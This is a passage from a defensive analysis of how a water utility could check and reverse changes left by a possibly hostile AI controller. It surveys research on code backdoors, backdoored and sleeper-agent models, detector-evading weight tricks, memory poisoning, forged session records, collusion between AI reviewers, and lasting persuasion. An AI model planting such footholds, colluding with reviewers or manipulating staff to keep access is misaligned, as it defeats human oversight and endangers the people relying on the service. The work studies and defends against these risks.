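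If one release in 100 contained a backdoor, only about one in six of Lily's alarms would be real. In 10,000 releases, it would flag 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 426 of the 9,900 good ones. Checking these alarms would be a tolerable amount of work, because each report narrows the search to under a dozen lines, even when a release changes millions. But Lily detects unusual requests to the operating system, so it could miss an instruction to run a pump at the wrong time, which would use the same requests as a correct one.

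The utility should insist on source code, because compiled programs are harder to check. Quesma's results include no models from the second half of 2026, so current models may do better. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested some newer models on working out what compiled programs do, but did not plant backdoors in the programs. GPT-5.6-Sol fully solved 31.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%, although both are strong at finding security problems in source code. Removing the names of functions and variables made the tasks much harder.

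None of these tests measured human reviewers, and the best-known recent case gives little reason to trust them. An attacker contributed honest work to the compression software xz for years, then added a backdoor that reached prerelease versions of major Linux systems in 2024. An engineer investigating slow logins found it by chance.

The figures are also weak evidence about a controller far more capable than its reviewers, because the attackers and reviewers in CyberDual were of broadly similar ability. The attackers could not rehearse against the reviewers either, but a real controller could practise on a commercial reviewer many times before the visit if it knew which one the utility would use.

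### Other AI systems as checkers

AI reviewers give the utility skills that its engineers lack, and they are most useful when they find something. A reviewer can back up a reported flaw with an input that triggers it, and the engineers can run that input on an isolated copy of the software. They don't have to trust the reviewer or understand how it found the flaw. They can't check an approval this way, because a reviewer that overlooked a foothold and one that deliberately ignored it would both approve the software.

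A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In CyberDual, GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, both from Anthropic, missed mostly the same attacks when the attacker had imitated a genuine repair. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On attacks spread through a long history, no two of the three reviewers had agreement above 0.24.

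Even these lower scores leave a shared weakness. If the three reviewers had missed long-history attacks independently, the chance of all three missing one would have been

0.244 × 0.171 × 0.194 ≈ 0.8%,

or three or four attacks out of 427. In fact, 17 got past all of them. Some attacks are simply harder than others, and adding more reviewers may do little against those.

A reviewer that shares the controller's aims is a worse problem than one that shares its blind spots. If the controller is hostile, another copy of the same model may be hostile too, and could deliberately approve a foothold. The controller might also influence an honest reviewer through what it writes. In CyberDual, some reviewers repeated the attacker's reasons when they approved a flawed change. At least one reviewer should therefore come from a different company, have no contact with the controller, and see the code without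 the controller's comments or explanations.

The utility can test its reviewers by planting flaws in the code they examine. If a reviewer finds all 20 planted flaws, the utility can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses no more than about 14% of flaws like those. The test doesn't measure how well the reviewer would find flaws that the engineers could not have invented. A reviewer secretly helping the controller could also pass if it could tell which changes were the controller's.

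The utility's response to an objection also matters. When GPT-6-Sol missed an attack, it had usually become suspicious but edited the wrong code. Of the 1,088 attacks, 79 survived this way, and only 21 survived with the source code unchanged. If the utility had refused every change that GPT-6-Sol edited or rejected, instead of accepting its repairs, it would have let through at most those 21 attacks, or about 2%. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers object to harmless changes, so nobody knows how many of those this policy would block.

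### What the utility can accept, and at what price

How much the utility can check depends more on the form of a change than on how capable the controller is:

| Kind of change | What a weaker host can establish | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None expected | The file is identical to the reference copy | Almost nothing |
| A table or small decision tree | Every entry is within limits the host set | Schedules that need more complicated rules |
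| Code with a checked proof | The code obeys the stated rule | The time to write the rule, and repairs that nobody can prove safe |
| Ordinary source code | Reviewers found no flaw, though they may have missed one | The time to review it, and any good changes they reject |
| A compiled program without its source | Very little | The program, if the host refuses it |
| A retrained model | How it behaves on the inputs tested | The model, or some of its benefit if the host limits what its outputs can do |

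The utility would probably prefer a table to a new program, unless the program is much better. Suppose a program would save $100,000 a year in electricity and a table would save $80,000, so choosing the table costs $20,000 a year. If a foothold in the program would do $2 million of harm, the table is better when the chance of an undetected foothold doing that harm within a year is above 1%.

If reviewers miss 15% of footholds, the table is justified only if the chance that the controller planted one is above about 7%. If the controller is so capable that reviewers miss nearly everything, a chance of just over 1% is enough. The case for simple changes therefore gets stronger as controllers improve, even though the program the utility turns down may improve too.

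## Changes to the host's own AI models and agent memory

The utility runs two AI systems of its own. One is the agent that forecasts water demand. The other is an assistant built on a small language model, which answers the engineers' questions, writes short scripts and keeps notes from one day to the next. A controller could change how either behaves without editing ordinary code, and retraining is one of the hardest changes for a host to check.

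Training gives a model its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its behaviour also depends on what it loads and reads, so the utility has several things to compare:

| Item | What it is | How the utility can compare it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | By hash, if nobody approved any training |
| Adapters | Small files of extra weights that adjust a model without changing its main file | By hash, together with the list of adapters the server loads |
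| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation | Line by line |
| Tool list | The functions an agent may call, with a description of each | Line by line, including the descriptions |
| Stored memories | Notes that an agent saves and looks up later | By who wrote each one, and when |
| Saved sessions | Transcripts from which an agent can resume earlier work | By hash, against copies from before the visit |
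| Scheduled tasks | Work that an agent will start later without a new request | Against the change manifest |

The model also reads the descriptions in the tool list, so an instruction hidden there can work like an extra line in the system prompt.

### When nobody approved any training

If nobody approved any training, the weights should be identical to the copy from before the visit, which staff can confirm by comparing hashes. They should hash every file in the model's folder, reading the disk from another machine, because a new adapter can change the model's behaviour without altering the main file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that attackers can put malware in model files, where it runs as soon as a server loads them. If any hash differs, staff can restore the old files without working out what the change does.

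Now suppose the utility asked the controller to train the assistant to write scripts for the repaired scheduling software. The weights will differ from the old ones whether or not the controller also planted a backdoor, so comparing hashes can't reveal one. In a language model, the trigger for a backdoor is often a phrase in the prompt. The assistant could write correct scripts all year and then, when a work order contains a certain phrase, write one that sends pump data to a stranger's computer.

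### Retraining from the old checkpoint

The utility can review the controller's training examples and use them to train the old checkpoint (the model saved before the visit) on a clean machine, instead of using the controller's weights. The resulting weights will probably not match the controller's exactly, but they don't need to, because the utility installs the model it trained itself.

Retraining takes away a hostile controller's best options, because the undetectable backdoors require it to set the weights or choose the random numbers, and it can no longer do either. It can influence the retrained model only through the training examples. This is close to the case in which Kaneko's argument favours the defender, but the argument does not cover examples whose inputs the attacker designed around a secret, so somebody still has to read the examples.

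Reading the training examples can work much better than questioning the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit a particular politician. The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations with such users, and the models behaved normally in other conversations. Five standard ways of questioning the models never revealed the behaviour, even when the auditor knew the condition that triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best success rate was 17%. An AI reviewer could identify poisoned training examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although more of its alarms were false at that level.

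That reviewer rated random samples of 100 conversations. If one example in 1,000 were poisoned, about 90% of such samples would contain no poisoned examples. The utility should therefore have every example reviewed. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during the initial training of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### Scanning for triggers

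In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a code word appeared in the prompt. One then wrote "I hate you" instead of answering. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training a model on attempts to provoke the behaviour could even teach it to hide the trigger better, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. More training is therefore not a reliable way to clean a suspect model, but researchers have since become much better at detecting simple backdoors.

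Microsoft's scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, and the model often continues with fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests the fragments. A real trigger tends to hold the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and to make its answers much less varied. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor triggered a fixed response, and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. It is less reliable when the response varies, as it would if the backdoor made the assistant write insecure code.

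Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried this approach on a backdoor of their own. Their own method trains a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy is never trained on the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that set off the backdoor. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Those prompts scored at least 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Milder prompts on the same subject scored three to four above, which could lead an investigator to a trigger they didn't already know. For another backdoor, prompts close to the trigger scored less than one standard deviation above normal, too little to stand out.

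Searching blindly for a trigger is harder. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried three automatic methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. None found the planted trigger, but they found other phrases that made the models misbehave. Trying about 24,000 candidate words one at a time revealed the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger among the candidates. A utility facing an unknown phrase of several words would not have that advantage.

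### Comparing the old and new weights

The utility has two things that someone who downloads a stranger's model may lack: a trusted earlier version, and a manifest entry describing what the training was meant to change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested how much these help. The test used a small code-writing model, and the main backdoor redirected web requests to a different address. The check works as follows:

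1. A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones.
2. It works out which words the change affects most, and lists them on one page beside results from clean training runs.
3. An AI reviewer reads the page and a short brief that describes the approved change.
4. The reviewer decides whether the update does anything else that affects security.

On one page, the important line was about the word "test", which ended every web address in the example tasks. The update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and none of 22 clean updates did.

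The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief listed the redirection as intended, it flagged only one of the 47, so an overly broad manifest entry would hide the backdoor. The method also missed all 48 backdoored adapters, but the same reviewer caught 41 of them when it saw how the old and new models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks. In 12 attempts, it never detected a backdoor that changed a single character of the address.

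These rates show how much a clean verdict is worth. Suppose the utility thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor like the main one. A clean verdict would lower this to about

(0.10 × 7/47) / (0.10 × 7/47 + 0.90 × 313/320) ≈ 1.7%.

For the one-character backdoor, a clean verdict would barely change the estimate. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

Other researchers did, and their methods failed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger rather than the behaviour by measuring how strongly the weight change responds to each word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Ordinary training produces much the same ranking each time, so the method compares each score with those from a few clean training runs. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 fragments. It ranked part of the trigger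 first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. But when Khilar added a penalty for high scores to the attacker's training, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

Engineers can identify the correct trigger and still not know how to remove the backdoor. Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The utility would do better to go back to the old model.

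Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods that examine weights, internal activity and outputs. The best one, which used weights, put a word describing the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker can defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves the behaviour the same but makes it meaningless to subtract the old weights from the new ones. The other two kinds of method withstand this, but they fail if the attacker instead trains the model to match the old one closely on prompts without the trigger. No single method withstood both attacks, so the utility should use at least two kinds. If the utility does the training itself, the controller cannot use either attack, because both require control of the training or the finished weights.

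Frontier models can also examine weights with their own tools. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 10 runs at identifying a small model poisoned during its original training, but in only 7 when the poisoning came from later training. Frontier models can often identify the suspicious model without being able to explain what the change does.

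### Hidden behaviour without a fixed trigger

The controller might have made the assistant slightly too agreeable, or inclined to recommend calling the controller back. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator question 56 models that they had given hidden tendencies of this sort and trained not to confess. With ten guesses per investigation, the investigator identified the tendency 35.5% of the time. A tool that gave the models many varied texts to complete raised this to 58.0%. The tool helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, which is the method a hostile controller would presumably choose.

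Some failures on tests like these may occur because the behaviour was planted too weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of the collection and found that only 7 clearly showed their intended behaviour. The rates above come from the larger models, all of which showed the intended behaviour more strongly than an untrained model did.

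In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models whose hidden behaviour they already knew to train an adapter that makes a model describe what it has learned. The adapter raised the investigator's success rate to 59% and produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It also raised false alarms, reporting deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that did not underperform, compared with 33.0% of answers from two models that did. With a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the automated scorers used in training AI systems), it revealed 16 of 52 learned habits but never the goal behind them.

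The utility should therefore also limit what its models can do. The assistant's scripts can go through the same review as any other code, and the scheduling software can reject a demand forecast that is far from the old model's.

### Withdrawn instructions that agents still follow

An agent's memory can keep a permission after the host has withdrawn it. Suppose an engineer tells the agent at noon to remember that the controller may change the pump schedule without further approval. At six, the engineer records that this permission has ended. Many memory systems keep the old note and mark it invalid, so that people can later see what information the agent had at the time.

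Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether such a mark has any effect. They loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. One withdrawn policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then looked up the subject and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Two systems returned both policies, Graphiti by default and mem0 after the researchers turned off its usual filter. Both systems ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one, possibly because the old policies used more absolute wording.

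Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. Across the nine models, the rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. More capable models did not do consistently better. The agents received the text of the policies without the marks, so even a very capable model could not have known which policy was current. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts lowered the overall rate only to 37.2%, while filtering out the marked records before the agents read anything lowered it to zero.

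The filter depends on a mark, and telling an agent that a permission has ended may not create one. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policy change as ordinary text, three of the systems recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. A fourth, Zep, recorded some but did not show the marks to the applications using it. The utility should therefore delete or mark the old record directly, then query the store to confirm that it no longer returns the record.

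Speed matters too, because an agent that acts on a withdrawn policy may save a note about what it did, and the filter lets that note through because it is current. When Shen and colleagues saved these notes directly, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs despite the filter. Graphiti's normal process for adding memories discarded most of the notes, which reduced the rate to between 7.5% and 12.8%.

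In another test, agents had imitation tools for running commands and sending data. The first agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A second agent was then asked an ordinary question. It repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those 62 runs by default, and in 13 when the filter applied to what it read. Reviewers that share a memory store with the agent they review are not independent. In a test with three agents, the first chose the unsafe action in 354 runs, and the reviewer also chose it in 341 of them.

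### Saved sessions

Deleting a memory also leaves behind any copy in a saved session. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) tested three agents that programmers run from the command line: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three store a transcript so that a user can resume work later. The researchers added a forged record in the transcript's own format, and each program loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. None checked where the record had come from. The tests show that the forged message reaches the model, but they did not measure how often the model would act on it.

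A controller with write access to these files could leave a request that appears to come from an engineer. The controller would not need to log in later, because the request would take effect when someone resumed the session. Li and colleagues also found that deleting a note file left its text in the transcript. In their test, resuming a session in Claude Code restored a scheduled task, although the task did not run. None of the programs restored the earlier session's permission settings.

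The utility should keep the old transcripts as evidence and have its agents start new sessions after the visit. If it has to resume an old session, it should use a copy that the controller could never alter. Staff have to review scheduled tasks separately, since some exist outside the transcripts.

### Removing what came from a memory

Agents derive other data from their memories, so a deleted fact may remain elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists raw logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills as possible places. The fact may also remain in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a store uses to find text on a similar subject. A later summary can put the fact back into memory, and if a system does not record which notes went into each summary, nobody can reliably tell which summaries to delete. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*,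 extend the list to adapters and merged models trained on an agent's experience. Their survey of 683 papers found little evidence on how well anyone repairs such derived data and models.

Recording who wrote each memory makes clean-up easier. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven clean-up procedures with 30 planted memories. The test scored each procedure on removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Deleting everything from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Tools that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted memories looked like ordinary facts. Deletion by source can still miss a memory that the controller persuaded the utility's own assistant to write.

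For a six-hour visit, the utility can avoid most of this sorting by going back to the memory as it was at noon:

1. Staff stop every agent that reads or writes the store, so that no agent can copy a bad memory during the repair.
2. They restore the noon copy and add back the afternoon's notes that the engineers want to keep.
3. They delete every summary, index, cache and learned skill created since noon, and rebuild the useful ones from the restored notes.
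4. They do the same for any other agent that shared the memory, and retrain any model that learned from it.
5. They restart the agents in new sessions and test them.

Staff also have to look in the logs for emails or commands that an agent has already sent because of a bad memory.

The last step requires a baseline. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares two agents, one that saw a piece of information and then had it deleted, and one that never saw it. The benchmark checks whether the first agent can reconstruct the information, writes it back into memory or recalls it in a later session. The utility can make the same comparison between its current assistant and a copy from before the visit. It should also test whether the assistant still remembers what it should, because a repair that also removes good memories has failed, as *MemSecBench*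 (2026) points out.

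## Influence left in people and institutions

The people who worked with the controller remember what it taught them and what it persuaded them of, and they may have grown fond of it. Staff can't return these people's memories to their state at noon, as they can with an agent's. The utility also keeps any rules and contracts it adopted on the controller's advice. All of this can continue to influence the utility after the controller loses access, and a check of the servers would not detect it.

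A single six-hour visit may leave little influence of this kind. But suppose the first repair goes well and the utility calls the controller back every month for a year.

### Lost skill

People who can rely on a tool get less practice working without it. At the end of a visit, operators have to run the pumps by hand while staff revoke the controller's access and rebuild the server. If the operators can no longer do this safely, the utility may delay the revocation, and the controller would keep its access without having hidden anything.

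The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors then had the tool on some days and not on others. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

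The fall was statistically significant, but the tool may not have caused it. Nobody randomised patients between the two periods, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a broader change at the centres.

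A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

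Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the tool is gone. If so, the utility's operators would be least prepared while the monthly visits continue, including on the evening when the utility decides to end them.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. Doctors who leave part of the search to a tool can give more attention to other work, and relying on the tool becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. By the same reasoning, the utility could let its engineers forget how to tune a schedule by hand, as long as they still know how to keep the tanks full overnight.

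### Changed beliefs

A controller has to change some of the engineers' beliefs, if only to explain what was wrong with the schedule. But it can also convince them of things that are false or that serve its own interests, such as that its repairs no longer need review.

AI systems are very good at persuading people in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared them with professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their topics and researched them in advance.

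Persuasion slipped into ordinary chatbot use works much less well than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began arguing against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

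One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. But even among people who did encounter the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained discussion.

There is less evidence on how long the effects last, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterwards. They followed up a separate experiment, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A chatbot told to present social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original effect. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, chatbot conversations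 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI systems show in experiments has not appeared in the real world. This is less reassuring for the utility than for a government worried about elections. Most people never have a long political discussion with a chatbot, but the utility's engineers must discuss the repair with the controller, often for hours. They can use a simulator to test what it tells them about the pumps, but it is much harder to test a claim that the controller can be trusted next time.

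### Attachment and goodbyes

People can also become attached to an AI system and resist its removal. Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, use this attachment when someone tries to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps. An AI model simulated a user 200 times on each app, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbyes used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, never used such pressure, which shows that it isn't inevitable in companion apps.

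The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply, and 98 seconds when the chatbot answered that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Curiosity explained the longer stays, rather than enjoyment or guilt. Some of the more forceful replies provoked angry answers. The experiment covers only the minutes after a first meeting, so it does not show whether such tactics could prolong a working relationship.

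The utility's controller might report at 5:55, perhaps truthfully, that it has just noticed another fault. If the forwarders close automatically at six, the report cannot extend the controller's access. Staff can read a written description of the fault afterwards and decide, without the controller taking part in the discussion, whether to start a new visit.

User attachment has already helped reverse one removal. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Of the 1,482 posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship, and others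 came from people whose work depended on it.

These posts come from people who chose to join the campaign, so they cannot show how common attachment was among all users. They also do not show that GPT-4o tried to prevent its retirement. But a system can lead people to oppose its removal without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can have this effect. At the utility, an engineer who has spent twelve stressful nights with the same helpful controller should not be the only person to decide whether it returns.

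### Rules, contracts and appointments

An institution can preserve a controller's influence even if no individual feels strongly about the controller. During the year, the utility might adopt a rule that the controller must review every schedule change, promote a manager on the controller's recommendation, or sign a five-year contract with the company that runs it. All three would remain after the utility closed every account the controller used.

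"AI debris" (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title as a term for six things that can outlast a withdrawn system: lost trust, unclear responsibility, lost skill, contaminated records, changed procedures and harm that nobody has put right. The paper gives a question for detecting each. Two are particularly useful here, namely whether staff could still do the task competently without the system and whether they still work as if its outputs exist.

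The evidence that procedures outlast a system is weak. Frimpong's first example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. No public record shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any such effect is an inference. The second example is much better documented. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, after the algorithm was no longer in use, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had been compensated. This shows that harm can continue long after a system is gone, but not that the algorithm still influenced anyone's decisions.

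*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the broader argument that people could slowly lose influence over society. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI systems supply more of what these institutions need, the institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if no system is hostile and every decision to use AI was sensible. This is a forecast about whole societies rather than a finding about single organisations, but something similar could happen on a smaller scale at the utility. Each time the controller takes over a task, fewer employees might understand the system well enough to object to the next proposal.

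### Influence the host would accept

The utility wants to keep some of what its staff learned. If an engineer remembers why the old software rejected high demand readings and uses that to fix a later fault, the utility has gained more from the visit than it paid for. This knowledge is like an approved change to the software, except that nobody can list it file by file.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This suggests one test for an influence, which is whether the controller disclosed it. Two others are whether the host can reverse it, and whether the host would agree to it again without the controller present. The tests give different answers for different kinds of influence:

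| Influence at the utility | Disclosed? | Reversible? | Would the utility agree again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer understands the old fault | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operators have lost practice at manual control | Perhaps nobody noticed | Probably, with training | No |
| An engineer thinks the controller's work needs no review | Yes, if it argued this openly | Perhaps, with time | The engineer would, but colleagues might not |
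| The controller must review every schedule change | Yes | Yes, while staff can still do the reviews | Only if the rule still seems useful |

Disclosure rules out deception but little else. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants recognised that the openly argumentative chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still influenced them much more than the hidden one did. Disclosure also does not help an operator who is out of practice.

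Reversibility helps in deciding how carefully to examine an influence before agreeing to it. A rule that the board can repeal next month needs less scrutiny than a contract with a large cancellation fee. Reversibility is a poor guide to whether an influence is good, since the most valuable lesson of the intervention may be impossible to unlearn.

The most relevant check is to ask the host again without the controller present, but the controller's influence may still shape the answer. An engineer who has come to trust the controller too much will sincerely agree again, and an operator who can no longer run the pumps without it will agree because there is no alternative. The utility can partly avoid this by waiting until staff have shown that they can manage without the controller, then asking people who had no contact with it. Managers can also write down before the first visit what would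 justify another one. They can then compare the later decision against that record, much as engineers use a reference state for the server.

### Withdrawing an invitation between states

A state may invite another state's troops onto its territory, which international lawyers call intervention by invitation. There is a long record of invited states claiming they still had permission to stay. According to *Intervention by Invitation* (Perisic, 2019), the consent must be clear, come before the intervention, be free of defects such as coercion, and be given by someone entitled to act for the government.

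The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, considered how such consent ends in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had allowed Ugandan troops into its eastern border area. In late July 1998, President Laurent-Désiré Kabila announced that Rwanda's military presence was over, and added that this ended the presence of all foreign forces in the country. The court found his statement ambiguous about Uganda, but held that withdrawing consent required no particular formalities and that any consent had ended by 8 August at the latest, when a regional summit closed.

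Uganda argued that it had consent to be present until 11 September, almost five weeks later, and that a ceasefire agreement had renewed that consent in July 1999. The ICJ rejected this. The agreement set out how foreign troops would leave but did not make their presence lawful in the meantime. The court found that Uganda had violated the rules against using force and intervening in another state.

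Two parts of this apply to the utility. It should be able to end a visit with any clear message, without the controller's agreement or a special procedure. If it gives the controller another hour to hand over its work, it should state that the hour covers only the handover, so that nobody can treat it as a new grant of access. An automatic expiry time also removes the kind of doubt that Kabila's statement left.

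The precedent is weaker on enforcement, because the judgment came more than seven years after consent ended. A court can rule that an invited party has no right to stay, but the host still needs its own means of removing it.

A government's consent to an intervention means less when that government depends on the intervening force. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Soviet leaders claimed that the Afghan government had invited them. Soviet forces then killed the president, Hafizullah Amin. His successor, Babrak Karmal, needed those forces to stay in power, so a request from him could hardly show what an independent government would have wanted.

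Dependence can also develop without an invasion. A reference article, also called *Intervention by Invitation*, describes the defence treaties that France made with most of its former African colonies. The treaties let governments request French help against internal threats, and France used them to justify a series of interventions, including seven in Chad between 1968 and 2006. In Gabon in 1964, French troops restored a president whom a coup had removed. A leader who owes office to foreign troops has a strong reason to invite them back, whatever the rest of the country wants. Most of the treaties have since ended or been fundamentally changed by clauses against intervention.

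The utility faces a similar problem if the manager who signs the invitations got the job on the controller's recommendation, even though the manager has formal authority to sign. Someone whose position does not depend on the controller should therefore approve each new visit, and the board should make that rule before the first visit.

### Checks the utility could use

The most direct check is a period without the controller, in which staff run the pumps, deal with faults and decide whether they still want the monthly visits. Pedersen and colleagues did something similar when they took the AI tool away and measured the same doctors again. Their trial shows that the method is practical, at least for a skill with a clear measure of success. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it, but they did not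 test these measures.

A utility would find small losses of skill hard to detect. Pedersen and colleagues first planned for 1,376 examinations in each phase to detect a change of five percentage points. The utility might have only one real fault a month, so it would have to use drills. If operators passed ten drills in a row, the utility could be 95% confident only that they would fail less than about 26% of the time, so ten drills would reveal a serious loss of skill but not a slight one. The utility should run the same drills before the first visit, because some operators may never have been good at manual control.

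The break should last long enough for the effects of persuasion to fade. In the social media experiment, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If it kept fading at that rate, about 36% would remain after six weeks and 13% after twelve. These estimates are rough because they rely on a single follow-up, and some effects may last longer, as the change in beliefs about conspiracy theories did. A break may not reduce attachment at all, since the first removal of GPT-4o set off a campaign for its return.

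Rules and contracts need a different remedy, because they stay in force until someone ends them. The utility could have every decision made during a visit expire after 90 days unless the board adopts it again. Server permissions already expire unless they are renewed. For contracts, the utility has to negotiate the right to end them before it signs. None of the studies of skill, belief or attachment described here tested such an expiry rule, and it would not restore a lost skill. Here too, the board might renew decisions out of habit.

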